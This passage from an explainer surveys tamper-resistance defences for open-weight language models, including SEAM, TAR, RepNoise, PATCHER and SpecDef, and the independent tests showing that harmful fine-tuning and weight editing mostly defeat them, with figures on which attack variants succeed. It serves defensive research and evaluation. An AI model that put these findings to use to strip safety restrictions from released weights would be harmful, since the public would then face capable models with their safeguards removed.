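|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 51.6% | 5.0% | 50.8% |
| Mildest | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
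| Moderate | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| Strongest | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

Fine-tuning made the ordinary model harmful but left it just as capable. The SEAM model still refused harmful requests after mild fine-tuning, and after strong fine-tuning it produced strings of common words and punctuation. When the researchers left the similarity part out of the training, attacks did little damage to general ability, which is good evidence that the opposed slopes cause the collapse.

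People could still fine-tune the protected model for harmless purposes. After training to judge whether film reviews were positive, it scored 94.4 percent, compared with 94.0 percent for the ordinary model. After training on school mathematics problems, it scored 17.3 percent, compared with 18.8 percent for the ordinary model. A law firm training the model to draft in its house style would probably not notice the difference.

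The results were more mixed on four other models, with 3 billion to 8 billion weights. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 percent while its ability stays above 30 percent. None of their main attacks compromised Llama 2, but one attack succeeded on each of two newer Llama models. In one case the protected model scored 17.5 percent for harmfulness and 40.4 percent for ability, which was still far less harmful than the unprotected version's 77.4 percent. On the largest of the four models, SEAM also reduced general ability from 61.5 to 55.2 percent before any attack.

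A more serious weakness appears in the paper's appendix. One way of altering the weights without harmful fine-tuning succeeded 98 percent of the time on the protected Llama 2 and 99 percent on the ordinary one. Additional training on more varied refusals cut the protected model's rate to 36 percent. SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning destructive, but an attacker who alters the weights in a different way does not set off the damage, much as Kuhn got past the Dallas chip without making it erase its key.

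Wang and colleagues say that they could not test SEAM on very large models, and that attacks designed to get around it while preserving the model's abilities need more study. Other researchers can check defences like SEAM with shared benchmarks such as TamperBench.

*CTRAP* (2025) describes a similar defence as a trap that stays dormant until someone attempts harmful fine-tuning. During training, the method calculates where one harmful update would move the weights, and trains the model to work badly with the resulting weights. In the paper's tests, harmful fine-tuning made the model collapse, a mixture of harmful and harmless examples made it collapse more slowly, and harmless examples left it intact. The model has no mechanism for detecting an attack, because the trap consists only of weights chosen so that harmful training makes the model work badly.

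### A file on a laptop

Someone could download a protected model to a laptop, keep a copy on a memory stick in a drawer, and then try each kind of self-destruction on the model.

Released weights have no crew to destroy them, because the developer is somewhere else and can delete only its own copies. The developer can't enforce a timer either. A program that runs the model could check the date and refuse to start, but the holder can change the date or use another program. The weights can't detect tampering, because they are a list of numbers that do nothing until a program reads them. They also don't wear out with use.

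After the EP-3 landed, the United States changed its keys, which made the captured ones useless because American radios stopped using them. The developer can't do the same to a downloaded model, because the model doesn't depend on anything the developer can change.

If fine-tuning makes a copy of the model collapse into nonsense, the holder can delete it and restore the original from a backup on a memory stick, losing only some computing time.

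Wang and colleagues tested whether a wrecked model could be repaired. They trained one for much longer than the attack that had wrecked it, but its general ability rose only from 24.5 percent to 25.8, compared with 51.6 originally. They conclude that recovery would be impractical for typical attackers. The difficulty of repair matters only if the attacker has no intact copy, since anyone with the original file doesn't need to repair the wrecked one.

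The difference from a captured missile is easy to put into numbers. Suppose each attempt to defeat a protection has a 5 percent chance of success and otherwise destroys the object. An enemy with one missile will fail 95 percent of the time. Someone with a downloaded model can make 100 attempts, and if the attempts are independent,

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 percent

If each attempt costs $20 and has a 5% chance of success, the average cost of a success is $20 ÷ 0.05 = $400. In practice, attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure will pay less than this on average, and one who keeps repeating an approach that cannot work will never succeed. A defence that reduced the chance of success to zero for every approach the attacker could afford would hold no matter how many copies the attacker had.

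The collapse itself adds little to such a defence. If the model had stayed harmless and capable after the failed fine-tuning, the attacker would be no closer to a harmful model and would have used the same resources. SEAM's contribution is to stop the attacker from getting harmful answers and a capable model together, at least by the routes it blocks.

Henderson and colleagues suggest that future designers might hide self-destruct triggers in a model's structure. This would be closer to a real tamper response, but it would work only if nobody found the trigger in a file that anyone can examine.

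Weights can fully self-destruct when they are inside a device and the opponent has no other copy. For example, the owner of an attack drone could encrypt its model and have a chip erase the key when a sensor detects interference, leaving the enemy without a usable copy. This approach would have the same problems with sensors, batteries and repair as other self-erasing devices.

For published weights, "self-destructing" can only mean that certain kinds of training ruin the copy being trained. This is useful if every easy way of making the model harmful also ruins it, but SEAM does not yet achieve that, even on Llama 2.

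## Training a model to resist alteration

SEAM is meant to ruin a model when someone fine-tunes it for harm. A developer may prefer a model that stays useful after fine-tuning but still refuses, or fails at, tasks the developer has ruled out. There is no public evidence on how well weapons resist alteration, but researchers have published both protections for AI models and their attempts to defeat them.

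### What counts as success

An attack on a restriction fails if it wrecks the model, and the developer has to keep the model useful too. As Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out, overwriting the weights with random noise would make a model very hard to misuse, but nobody would want it. A protection therefore succeeds only if it meets two conditions:

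- The released model is still good at ordinary tasks.
- No attack within a stated limit produces a model that is both unrestricted and capable.

Tamirisa and colleagues set the limit well below the work needed to train a new model. Most of their tests allowed 500 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the more ambitious aim of making a safeguard's removal take about as much work as retraining the model.

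Ordinary refusal training falls far short of either standard. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusts the weights, written θ, until refusals become likely:

minimise: refusal error(θ)

This formula covers only the model as released, so it gives the same score to two sets of weights that refuse equally well, even if a few steps of fine-tuning would make one of them answer everything. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps of harmful fine-tuning have consistently undone even the best ordinary safeguards, including unlearning.

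### Simulating the attacker

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method from Tamirisa and colleagues, trains a model against a simulated attacker. It builds on the cycle that Henderson and colleagues tried on a miniature BERT, but Tamirisa's team applied it to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. In their main experiments, they tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

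They begin with an ordinary safeguard, which trains the model to respond to dangerous text with random internal signals. These signals are the numbers that pass from one stage of the model's calculation to the next. The safeguard does not have to resist tampering at this point. They then repeat a cycle 750 times:

1. Make a copy of the model and fine-tune it for 64 steps on material that could restore the dangerous knowledge.
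2. Measure how much of that knowledge the copy now shows.
3. Calculate which change to the copy's weights would reduce it, and make that change to the original model.
4. Adjust the original model at the same time to preserve its general ability.

The simulated attacks vary from one cycle to the next. The whole objective is

minimise: a × average harm(θ after a simulated attack) + b × lost ability(θ)

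The numbers a and b set how much each part counts. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues used a = 4 and b = 1. Lost ability combines the model's error in predicting ordinary text with a measure of how far its internal signals have moved:

lost ability = prediction error + (distance between old and new signals)²

In the third step of the cycle, TAR simplifies the calculation by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. Suppose the attack moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, and the harm would fall if the weight at 0.53 were a little lower. TAR then lowers the original 0.50. An exact calculation would have to trace how a small change to the original weights affects all 64 steps of the attack, which may not be feasible for a model this large.

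The way TAR measures harm turned out to matter a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had trained their model to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error exploded during the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the attacker soon recovered. They had more success by making the attacked copy uncertain. They measured its uncertainty as entropy:

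entropy = −(sum of p × log p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Entropy is highest when every word is equally likely, so a copy with high entropy on dangerous text is only guessing. With this measure, the simulated attackers eventually made no progress in any of their 64 steps.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the finished models with the same public questions that O'Brien and colleagues used to stand in for dangerous biology, along with matching sets for chemistry and cybersecurity. Guessing scores 25 percent. The last column gives the average score after 24 to 26 different fine-tuning attacks.

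| Restricted subject | Protection | General knowledge | Restricted subject, before attack | Restricted subject, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology | Earlier unlearning method | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry | Earlier unlearning method | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
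| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity | Earlier unlearning method | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

The earlier method seemed to work until someone fine-tuned the model, and then most of the knowledge came back. TAR held up much better on average, but it cost the model a good deal of unrelated knowledge:

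(12.6 + 11.7 + 7.5) ÷ 3 = 10.6 percentage points

The averages also make TAR look safer than it was. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the model at 30 percent or below, but six raised it above 50 percent, including one that reached 68 percent. An attacker can try several methods and keep the best result, so the 68 percent matters more than the average of 35 percent. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that resistance varied with the kind of fine-tuning, and they think developers could patch particular weaknesses as they find them.

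They also used TAR to strengthen refusals, with less success. After fine-tuning, the protected model gave harmful answers to 63.9 percent of test requests, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten before any attack.

### Other ways to prepare for an attack

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, compared the formulas behind 15 defences and found that they all prepare for a limited attacker. TAR and several others simulate a short attack. Representation noising, or RepNoise, works on the internal signals that harmful answers produce in the model:

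minimise: ordinary error − b × error on harmful answers + a × distance of harmful signals from noise

The minus sign rewards the model for doing badly on harmful answers. The last part pushes the signals for those answers towards random noise, which should leave an attacker little to build on when fine-tuning.

Some forms of resistant unlearning prepare for small changes to the weights. If δ is any shift below a certain size, the developer tries to

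minimise: the largest unlearning error(θ + δ)

The knowledge should then stay hidden wherever a short attack could move the weights.

Zloczower and colleagues expect each of these protections to wear off as fine-tuning continues. Nothing enforces them once the attacker has the file. An attacker who fine-tunes for long enough will move the weights further than δ, or train well past the point where TAR's simulated attacks stopped. RepNoise scrambles the signals in the released model, but fine-tuning can produce new ones.

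### How the early claims fell

The first reported results were strong. The RepNoise paper reported that its model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. An early version of the TAR paper tested against 28 attacks and claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), from Princeton University and Google, checked both claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the protected models the designers had published and only the kinds of attack the designers had said those models could resist.

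The original RepNoise test used the training examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. In several set-ups, the most harmful result was almost as bad as the unprotected model's. They also made five attempts at each of three attacks that had failed, or only partly worked, against TAR's biology model. Each attack raised the score above 60 percent at least once, close to the original model's score.

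The designers' figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues obtained, so there is no reason to think they were wrong, but a single run gave too little information.

How researchers ask the questions can also change the result. An early TAR model scored about 25 percent on the biology test, about what a model with no knowledge of biology would score. When Qi and colleagues changed the question format and read each full reply, it scored more than 45 percent. A later TAR model did not have this weakness, but it reacted too strongly to harmless biology questions.

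Both methods were supposed to remove harmful information. To check this, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the protected models on material without that information, and most of the lost ability came back. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had passed a similar test.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information from a model does not by itself guarantee that it will be slow to restore. They also dispute that filtering explains the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured. Rosati led the work on RepNoise as well.

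The published version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps, a smaller claim than in the early version, and thanks several members of Qi's team for their comments. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may make some attacks require more resources. They want developers to state exactly which attacks a protection covers, as safe makers do. A safe rated TL-15, for example, can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

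Casper and colleagues found the same gap across the field. Designers often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but outside testers have found none that withstands more than several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated that estimate in August 2026.

The gap is smaller than the numbers suggest, because one step usually covers several examples. At eight examples per step, for instance, the RepNoise claim comes to

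10,000 ÷ 8 = 1,250 steps

That is still several times what outsiders have found. Designers are at a disadvantage when testing their own work, even when they try hard to break it. Tamirisa and colleagues added new attacks to their list when those attacks defeated unfinished versions of TAR. This improved the method, but they had then adjusted the final version to withstand some of the attacks they tested it with. Outside evaluation, which the US anti-tamper directive requires for weapons, helps avoid this problem.

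### TamperBench

Different research teams had tested their defences with different attacks, models and measures of harm, so it was hard to tell which defence was best. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models. The models had up to 8 billion weights and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of one Llama 3 model to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR.

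Hossain and colleagues used nine kinds of tampering. Two were harmless fine-tuning, of the sort that might damage a safeguard by accident. Six were deliberately harmful fine-tuning, and one altered the model's internal signals while it ran. For each pairing of a model with a kind of tampering, they ran 40 trials with different settings:

21 models × 9 kinds of tampering × 40 trials = 7,560 trials

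The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. From each set of 40 trials, they took the most harmful result among those in which the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For example, a model that started at 50 percent had to score at least 45 percent afterward.

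Without that limit, the results would have included models that the attacks had badly damaged. One attack on a Qwen model with 8 billion weights gave it a high harmfulness score but cut its general ability from 59 to 18 percent.

Even with the limit, at least one kind of tampering raised every model's harmfulness above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller experiments on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave scores of 0.88 and 0.93, so size alone did not protect a model.

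TAR reduced the worst harm score of its Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76. However, even before any attack, the protected model scored only about 18 percent on the general test, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended one. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Most users would probably not accept such a large loss for a fairly small reduction in harm.

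Hossain and colleagues also added seven published defences to three models. Four of the defences barely changed average harmfulness under deliberate attack for the two models that already had safety training. TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two more defences cut the Llama models' general ability from 38–46 percent to 7–9 percent, and the models still became harmful when attacked.

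These tests cover models that refuse, but not models trained on filtered data. Hossain and colleagues also used the defences' default settings, which may not suit every model. When they tuned two of the defences more carefully, neither withstood a full-strength attack.

### How to score a collapse

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure a model throughout an attack, because a safeguard that lasts 400 steps is better than one that lasts 50 even if both fail in the end. Every 100 steps they calculate

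resistance = safety × capability

Resistance is safety multiplied by capability. Safety is the share of dangerous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. Multiplying them prevents a useless model from getting a high score just because it is safe. If safety is 0.9, resistance is 0.54 when capability is 0.6, but only 0.09 when capability is 0.1. The results are then combined over 500 steps.

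TAR came last of the 11 models tested. Its safety score was excellent, at 0.917, but its capability score was only 0.144. A small Microsoft model with no special defence against tampering came first.

This ranking is open to question because the formula counts any loss of capability against the defence. If a model collapses when an attacker fine-tunes it, the attacker has failed, so the developer might consider that a success. SEAM is designed to cause this kind of collapse. A loss of capability before the attack, however, affects every user. *TamperBench* shows that TAR had this problem, so its low rank is not just a result of the formula. Dahlgren and Muhamed also used only 100 questions from each test, so small differences between models may not mean much.

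A fairer test would report the released model's capability separately from the attacked copy's. A developer wants the released model to be capable, but when an attack removes the restriction, the developer would be glad if the attacked copy became useless.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested their prediction that protection wears off. They applied six defences to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and attacked each protected model with three versions of the same harmful fine-tuning:

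6 defences × 4 models × 3 versions = 72 attacks

The 72 attacks used the same examples throughout and continued training for longer than many of the original tests had. All of them left the model more harmful than it was at release. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average.

The results for Llama 3.1 were especially discouraging. After the strongest version of the attack, the six protected models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 for harmfulness, while the unprotected model scored 0.528. On a Llama 2 model protected by one of the defences, the attack raised harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393 and general ability from 45 to 54 percent, leaving the attacker with a more capable model than the developer had released.

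One defence, VAA, did hold on one model. VAA trains a model to keep refusing when its weights change slightly, and it kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 in all three attacks. But it had already reduced Zephyr's general ability from 66 to about 43 percent. On a Qwen model, harmfulness rose to 0.241 despite VAA. The defence still had some value there, because the attack cut general ability from about 46 to 26 percent and left the attacker with a poor model.

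The six defences included CTRAP, the trap described in the previous section. On Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 under the strongest attack, and general ability fell only from 57 to 50 percent. This drop in ability was much smaller than the collapse that CTRAP's designers reported in their own tests.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, so small differences could be due to chance. They did not test TAR, RepNoise or SEAM, and nobody knows whether VAA would have protected Zephyr against an attack much longer than the longest one they ran. The general pattern is still convincing because it appeared in every attack on all four models.

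Fine-tuning is also only one way to get around a safeguard. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning were weak against methods that use less compute and need no training.

### The defenders' reply

If a model fails because its developer simulated too short an attack, the developer can simulate a longer one. With TAR, the computation required then grows quickly, because every adjustment to the model requires a new simulated attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) describes PATCHER, a method that needs less computation. Its designers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, use each simulated attack many times.

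PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records how far each weight has moved. This shift, δ, stands for the whole attack. The method then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers both with the shift and without it:

minimise: ½ × error on safe answers(θ + δ) + ½ × error on safe answers(θ)

After that, it simulates a new attack on the improved model and repeats the process, for 15 rounds in all. TAR needs up to 64 steps of simulated attack for each adjustment, but PATCHER needs only

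300 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3 steps

PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long when the attack and the defence ran in parallel on separate chips. The main tests used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The designers counted how often each protected model, after harmful fine-tuning, gave fully harmful answers to requests from three sets.

| Protection | First set | Second set | Third set |
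|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

This is a large improvement, and the model could still learn school mathematics from harmless examples. TAR's poor result deserves less weight, because the PATCHER paper was testing a rival method on a different model from the one used in TAR's own paper.

The results in the table come from an attack that used the same type of harmful examples as PATCHER's simulated attack. With one unfamiliar type, the model gave harmful answers to 71.4 percent of the first set of requests, little better than the 76.1 percent after ordinary training. The protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a great deal, but lengthening it further added little. The designers suggest that a simulated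 attack, however long, stops resembling the real one if the two use different data.

Independent tests of PATCHER would be valuable, because RepNoise and TAR also looked strong when their own designers tested them. Most of the fine-tuning examples in PATCHER's main test were harmless, but Zloczower and colleagues used only harmful ones, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

Casper and colleagues suggest several other improvements. Developers could simulate a wider range of attacks, since most methods train against only a narrow class. They could run the resistance training for much longer, or include it in the model's original training. They could also study models that never learned a subject and try to make models trained to forget it resemble them more closely. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a basic limit to how deeply later training can remove what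 a model has learned.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends several layers of safeguards. A developer might filter the training data and then train the model to resist alteration. Layering works best if an attacker has to defeat each layer separately. If two protections each take 500 fine-tuning steps to remove, removing both might then take 1,000. But because both are in the same weights, a single fine-tuning run might remove them together in little more than 500. Researchers therefore have to test the layers together as well as individually.

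Existing defences work better against milder fine-tuning. When Hossain and colleagues greatly weakened one attack, a carefully tuned defence called Booster reduced harmfulness on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, and TAR reduced it on one of the Llama models from 0.39 to 0.22. Another defence, CRL, did little against deliberate attacks, but after harmless fine-tuning it lowered average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26. That would help a law firm that trains a model on its own documents and might otherwise remove the safeguards without meaning to or noticing.

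Better testing would help developers make more modest and reliable claims. Zloczower and colleagues recommend tracking a model's capability as well as its harmfulness throughout an attack, and attacking an unprotected model in the same way for comparison. *TamperBench* makes its attacks and tests available to other researchers, so a developer could use them before releasing a model. In March 2026, however, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had published the results of harmful fine-tuning tests done before release.

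## What can be promised: delay, against whom, and on what evidence

Nobody in either field can promise permanent protection. GAO wrote in its 2004 audit that anti-tamper techniques will not prevent an opponent from exploiting a weapon but are meant to delay or discourage the attempt. Casper and colleagues likewise hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard on an AI model, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

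### The terms of a guarantee

A lock that holds for a year against a teenager with a screwdriver may last a minute against a locksmith. To be useful, a promise of delay has to name the attacker, the attacker's budget, the time the protection should last and the chance that it fails sooner:

probability (attacker A, spending at most B, succeeds within time T) ≤ p

A promise of delay also has to define what counts as success for the attacker, such as reading a missile's software well enough to update a jammer, or producing a capable, unrestricted copy of a model.

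The TL-15 rating for safes specifies an expert attacker, common burglary tools and 15 minutes, but no probability. The US armed forces have not published any of these four terms for a particular weapon. AI researchers usually state a budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning, but rarely give a probability.

The terms depend on one another. Six of the 26 attacks on TAR's biology model raised its score above 50 percent, so an attacker who picked an attack at random would have this chance of success:

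6 ÷ 26 ≈ 23 percent

An attacker who could try all 26 would be certain to succeed, so the same model has a failure rate of 23 percent or 100 percent, depending on how many the attacker can try.

### How long protection needs to last

Huber and Scott advise programme managers to compare how long a protection will hold with how long the technology will stay critical. Their example of $10 million for five years of protection works out to $2 million a year only if the secret is worth keeping for all five years. More generally,

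useful protection = the shorter of (time the protection holds, time the secret stays valuable)

If commercial products will overtake the technology in three years, each useful year of protection costs about $3.3 million. A technique that held for ten years at the same price would be no better value, because for the last seven it would be protecting technology that commercial products had already overtaken.

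The protection only has to work from the day an opponent gets the weapon. If an army keeps a missile in service for 15 years and loses the first one in year 12, three years of protection are enough. The programme office can't know in advance when the first loss will happen, and a missile sold abroad may be in a foreign laboratory within months of delivery.

An owner also needs less delay if it can quickly replace what was compromised. The United States replaced almost all the EP-3's encryption keys within 15 hours, so protection that lasted a day would have been enough for those keys. Huber and Scott suggest estimating the cost of replacing a compromised technology before deciding how much to spend on protecting it.

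The rule is harder to apply to AI models because dangerous knowledge may not go out of date. A missile's anti-jamming software loses its value when the missile leaves service, but instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous could do as much harm in ten years as today.

A model's protection loses its value once people can get the same help from another source. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best models overall. If another developer releases an equally capable unprotected model a year later, protection that lasts longer than that year adds little. A safeguard stays useful for longer only if other developers protect their models too.

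### How long copying has taken

Three well-known cases give a rough idea of how long states have needed to turn captured equipment into a copy.

| Weapon | How the opponent got it | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American B-29 bomber | Three landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944, the first in July | The Soviet copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947 | Almost three years |
| American AIM-9 Sidewinder missile | One reportedly lodged unexploded in a Chinese fighter in September 1958 | The Soviet copy entered service in about 1960 | About two years |
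| Israeli Spike anti-tank missile | Hezbollah reportedly captured some in Lebanon in 2006 | Iran showed a similar missile, the Almas, in about 2020 | Up to about 14 years |

These times are imprecise. Stalin did not order Soviet engineers to copy the B-29 until June 1945, so they took about two years to reach the first flight. Huber and Scott say only that the Soviets copied the Sidewinder "quickly". Iran may have finished its missile long before showing it, and outsiders infer mainly from its appearance and from reports of the capture that it is a copy.

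The cases also provide little evidence about anti-tamper protection. The B-29 and the early Sidewinder came decades before the American anti-tamper policy, and no public account describes what protection the Spike had. Most of the delay came from manufacturing. Soviet factories had to reproduce thousands of American parts using metric materials, which would have taken a long time even with a complete set of drawings.

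An opponent who wants only a countermeasure doesn't need to manufacture a copy of the weapon. In Huber and Scott's scenario, the enemy needs only to read the missile's software and update a jammer. A programme manager who expected two years of safety because the Sidewinder took two years to copy could therefore be badly wrong. Famous cases of copying are also a biased sample, since a state that tried to copy a weapon and failed would have no reason to announce it.

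### Adding bits to a key

Encryption gives the clearest example of a delay a designer can calculate. Huber and Scott reproduce a table from a 1997 newspaper article showing how long it would take to break keys of different lengths.

| Key length | Time to break |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2 seconds |
| 56 bits | 35 hours |
| 64 bits | 1 year |
| 80 bits | 70,000 years |
| 112 bits | 10¹⁴ years |
| 128 bits | 10¹⁹ years |

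A bit is a single 0 or 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker who has to try them one by one needs twice as long. Going from 56 bits to 64 adds eight bits:

35 hours × 2⁸ = 35 × 256 = 8,960 hours, or about one year

The owner barely notices the extra eight bits, while the attacker's work grows 256-fold. Few other protections offer such a favourable exchange.

The times assume the computers of 1997. They were realistic then. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for the purpose. But a weapon may stay in service for decades. If computers double in speed every two years, they become about 1,000 times faster in 20 years. The 64-bit key that took a year would then take less than nine hours and the 80-bit key about 70 years, while the 128-bit key would still take far too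 long to find.

A long key sets the delay only if guessing the key is the quickest way in:

actual delay = time taken by the attacker's quickest route

Kuhn defeated the Dallas chip in less than three months by getting around its cipher. A key that would take 70,000 years to guess protects a device for only three months if an attacker can get around it in that time. Huber and Scott make the same point with the example of an owner who fits a special lock to the front door and leaves the back gate open.

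### Slowing down fine-tuning

An attacker who fine-tunes a model has no key to guess, but the developer would still like a quantity that works like key length, one that is easy to increase and makes the attacker's work much longer. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) investigates one candidate, the curvature of the model's error.

Curvature is how quickly the slope of the error changes as the weights move. Someone walking down into a valley in fog, guided only by the slope underfoot, can take long strides if the valley is broad. In a narrow ravine, a long stride could land them on the opposite wall, higher than where they started, so they have to take many short ones.

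For an idealised form of fine-tuning, in which the error is shaped like a smooth bowl, the number of steps is

steps = √(2 × L × D² ÷ ε) − 1

L is the greatest curvature, D is the distance from the starting weights to the target weights, and ε is how much error the attacker will accept at the end. With L = 100, D = 1 and ε = 0.02,

steps = √(2 × 100 × 1 ÷ 0.02) − 1 = √10,000 − 1 = 99

If the developer makes the curvature 100 times greater, so that L = 10,000, the result is 999, or about ten times as many steps.

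The formula gives the maximum number of steps an attacker will need when using the best method of this kind, though the attacker may finish sooner. Mathematicians have also shown that no method that relies only on slopes can do much better on the hardest problems of this type, but a particular model may be easier. The formula shows why curvature slows fine-tuning, but it does not guarantee the developer any minimum delay.

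Rosati and colleagues prove that certain properties of a model's weights set a lower bound on the curvature, so a developer can raise the curvature deliberately. They see less opportunity to increase D, the distance from the model's starting weights to the weights an attacker wants, because a model with general knowledge already starts close to them.

#### Results for existing defences

The same paper tested ten earlier defences by fine-tuning each protected model until it scored above 60 percent on the questions usually used as a proxy for dangerous biology knowledge. It tried five versions of the attack on most models. The table gives the average number of steps the fastest version took.

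| Protection | Score before attack | Steps to pass 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1) | 48.2% | 10 |
| ELM, an unlearning method | 20.4% | 20 |
| RMU, another unlearning method | 25.9% | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 30 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 |
| Filtered training data, from *Deep Ignorance* | 40.8% | 126 |

Filtering lasted longest, at 126 steps, but that is far fewer than the 10,000 O'Brien and colleagues used in their own tests. The two teams measured success differently, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

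How long TAR's protection lasts depends heavily on the attacker. The fastest version of the attack defeated it in 66 steps, but under the gentlest version the model still scored only 30.7 percent after 510. A designer who had tried only the gentlest version could truthfully have reported that the protection withstood 510 steps.

Rosati and colleagues then tested their own defence, SpecDef, which rewrites a few parts of the model so that it gives the same answers but has far greater curvature. When applied strongly enough, SpecDef made a Llama model break down within about ten steps under every version of the attack, and the broken model scored no better than guessing. Before the attack, the protected model's scores on four general tests were within one percentage point of the original's.

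SpecDef also worked on a model with 20 billion weights, although a weaker setting did not reliably protect it. It was also tested on an image generator that other training had largely stopped from producing nudity. After fine-tuning meant to bring the nudity back, the generator produced it in about 62 of 205 images on average with an earlier defence, IMMA, and in none with SpecDef.

These are the best results in the paper, but in them a collapse counts as a success for the defence. As with SEAM, anyone whose copy collapses still has the original file and can try something else.

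#### What a knowledgeable attacker pays

Rosati and colleagues also prove that someone who understands a defence of this kind can undo it by training a larger model, using compute that grows at most in proportion to the increase in size. This is also an upper bound, but this one favours the attacker, who never needs more compute than that and might find a method that needs less. Rosati and colleagues think such a method is unlikely, but they have not proved that none exists.

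In their experiments, the cost of undoing the defence rose with the logarithm of its strength, meaning the factor by which it multiplies certain values in the model:

cost of undoing ∝ log(strength)

A developer who increases curvature from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only doubles the attacker's work, because the logarithm rises from 3 to 6. Adding ten bits to an encryption key, by comparison, makes the attacker's search about 1,000 times longer. Like key length, curvature can be easy to increase, but it does not give the developer the same advantage over a skilled attacker.

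The proof covers a broad class of defences that slow fine-tuning by raising curvature, under some standard assumptions about how the model is built. It does not rule out a better defence based on a different principle, and Rosati and colleagues recommend looking for one. For now, they consider SpecDef useful against accidental misuse, but claim much less for it against skilled, well-funded attackers.

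### One success is enough

The owner of a weapon benefits from every year of delay, even if the protection eventually fails. The Fokker synchroniser helped the Germans for almost a year before the Allies captured one. An enemy who learns the secret may share it with a few allies, as China reportedly did when it passed the captured Sidewinder to the Soviet Union.

Copying a published model requires no factory, so once one person posts a version with the protection removed, the protection also fails against people who could not have removed it themselves.

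Large numbers of attackers make the first success come sooner. Suppose a skilled person would need ten years on average to defeat a safeguard, with the same small chance of success every week, and 100 such people work on it independently. The average wait for the first success is

10 years ÷ 100 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

A weapon designer facing one enemy laboratory could expect the same protection to last ten years on average. These figures are invented, and real attackers do not work independently. They share ideas, which speeds them up, but many may also give up after trying the same approach.

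Supporters of tamper resistance can reply that delay is still worth having, because it deters people with little skill and gives everyone else time to prepare.

Deterrence is a good argument as long as altered copies are hard to find. A merely curious person may give up if their first attempt to alter a model produces nonsense. Websites that host models could help by removing altered versions, but Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify models that break their rules. Researchers are working on ways to trace an altered model back to the one it came from, which might make this easier, though a site can delete only the copies it hosts.

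The argument about buying time depends on what causes the delay. Suppose each step of fine-tuning takes two seconds:

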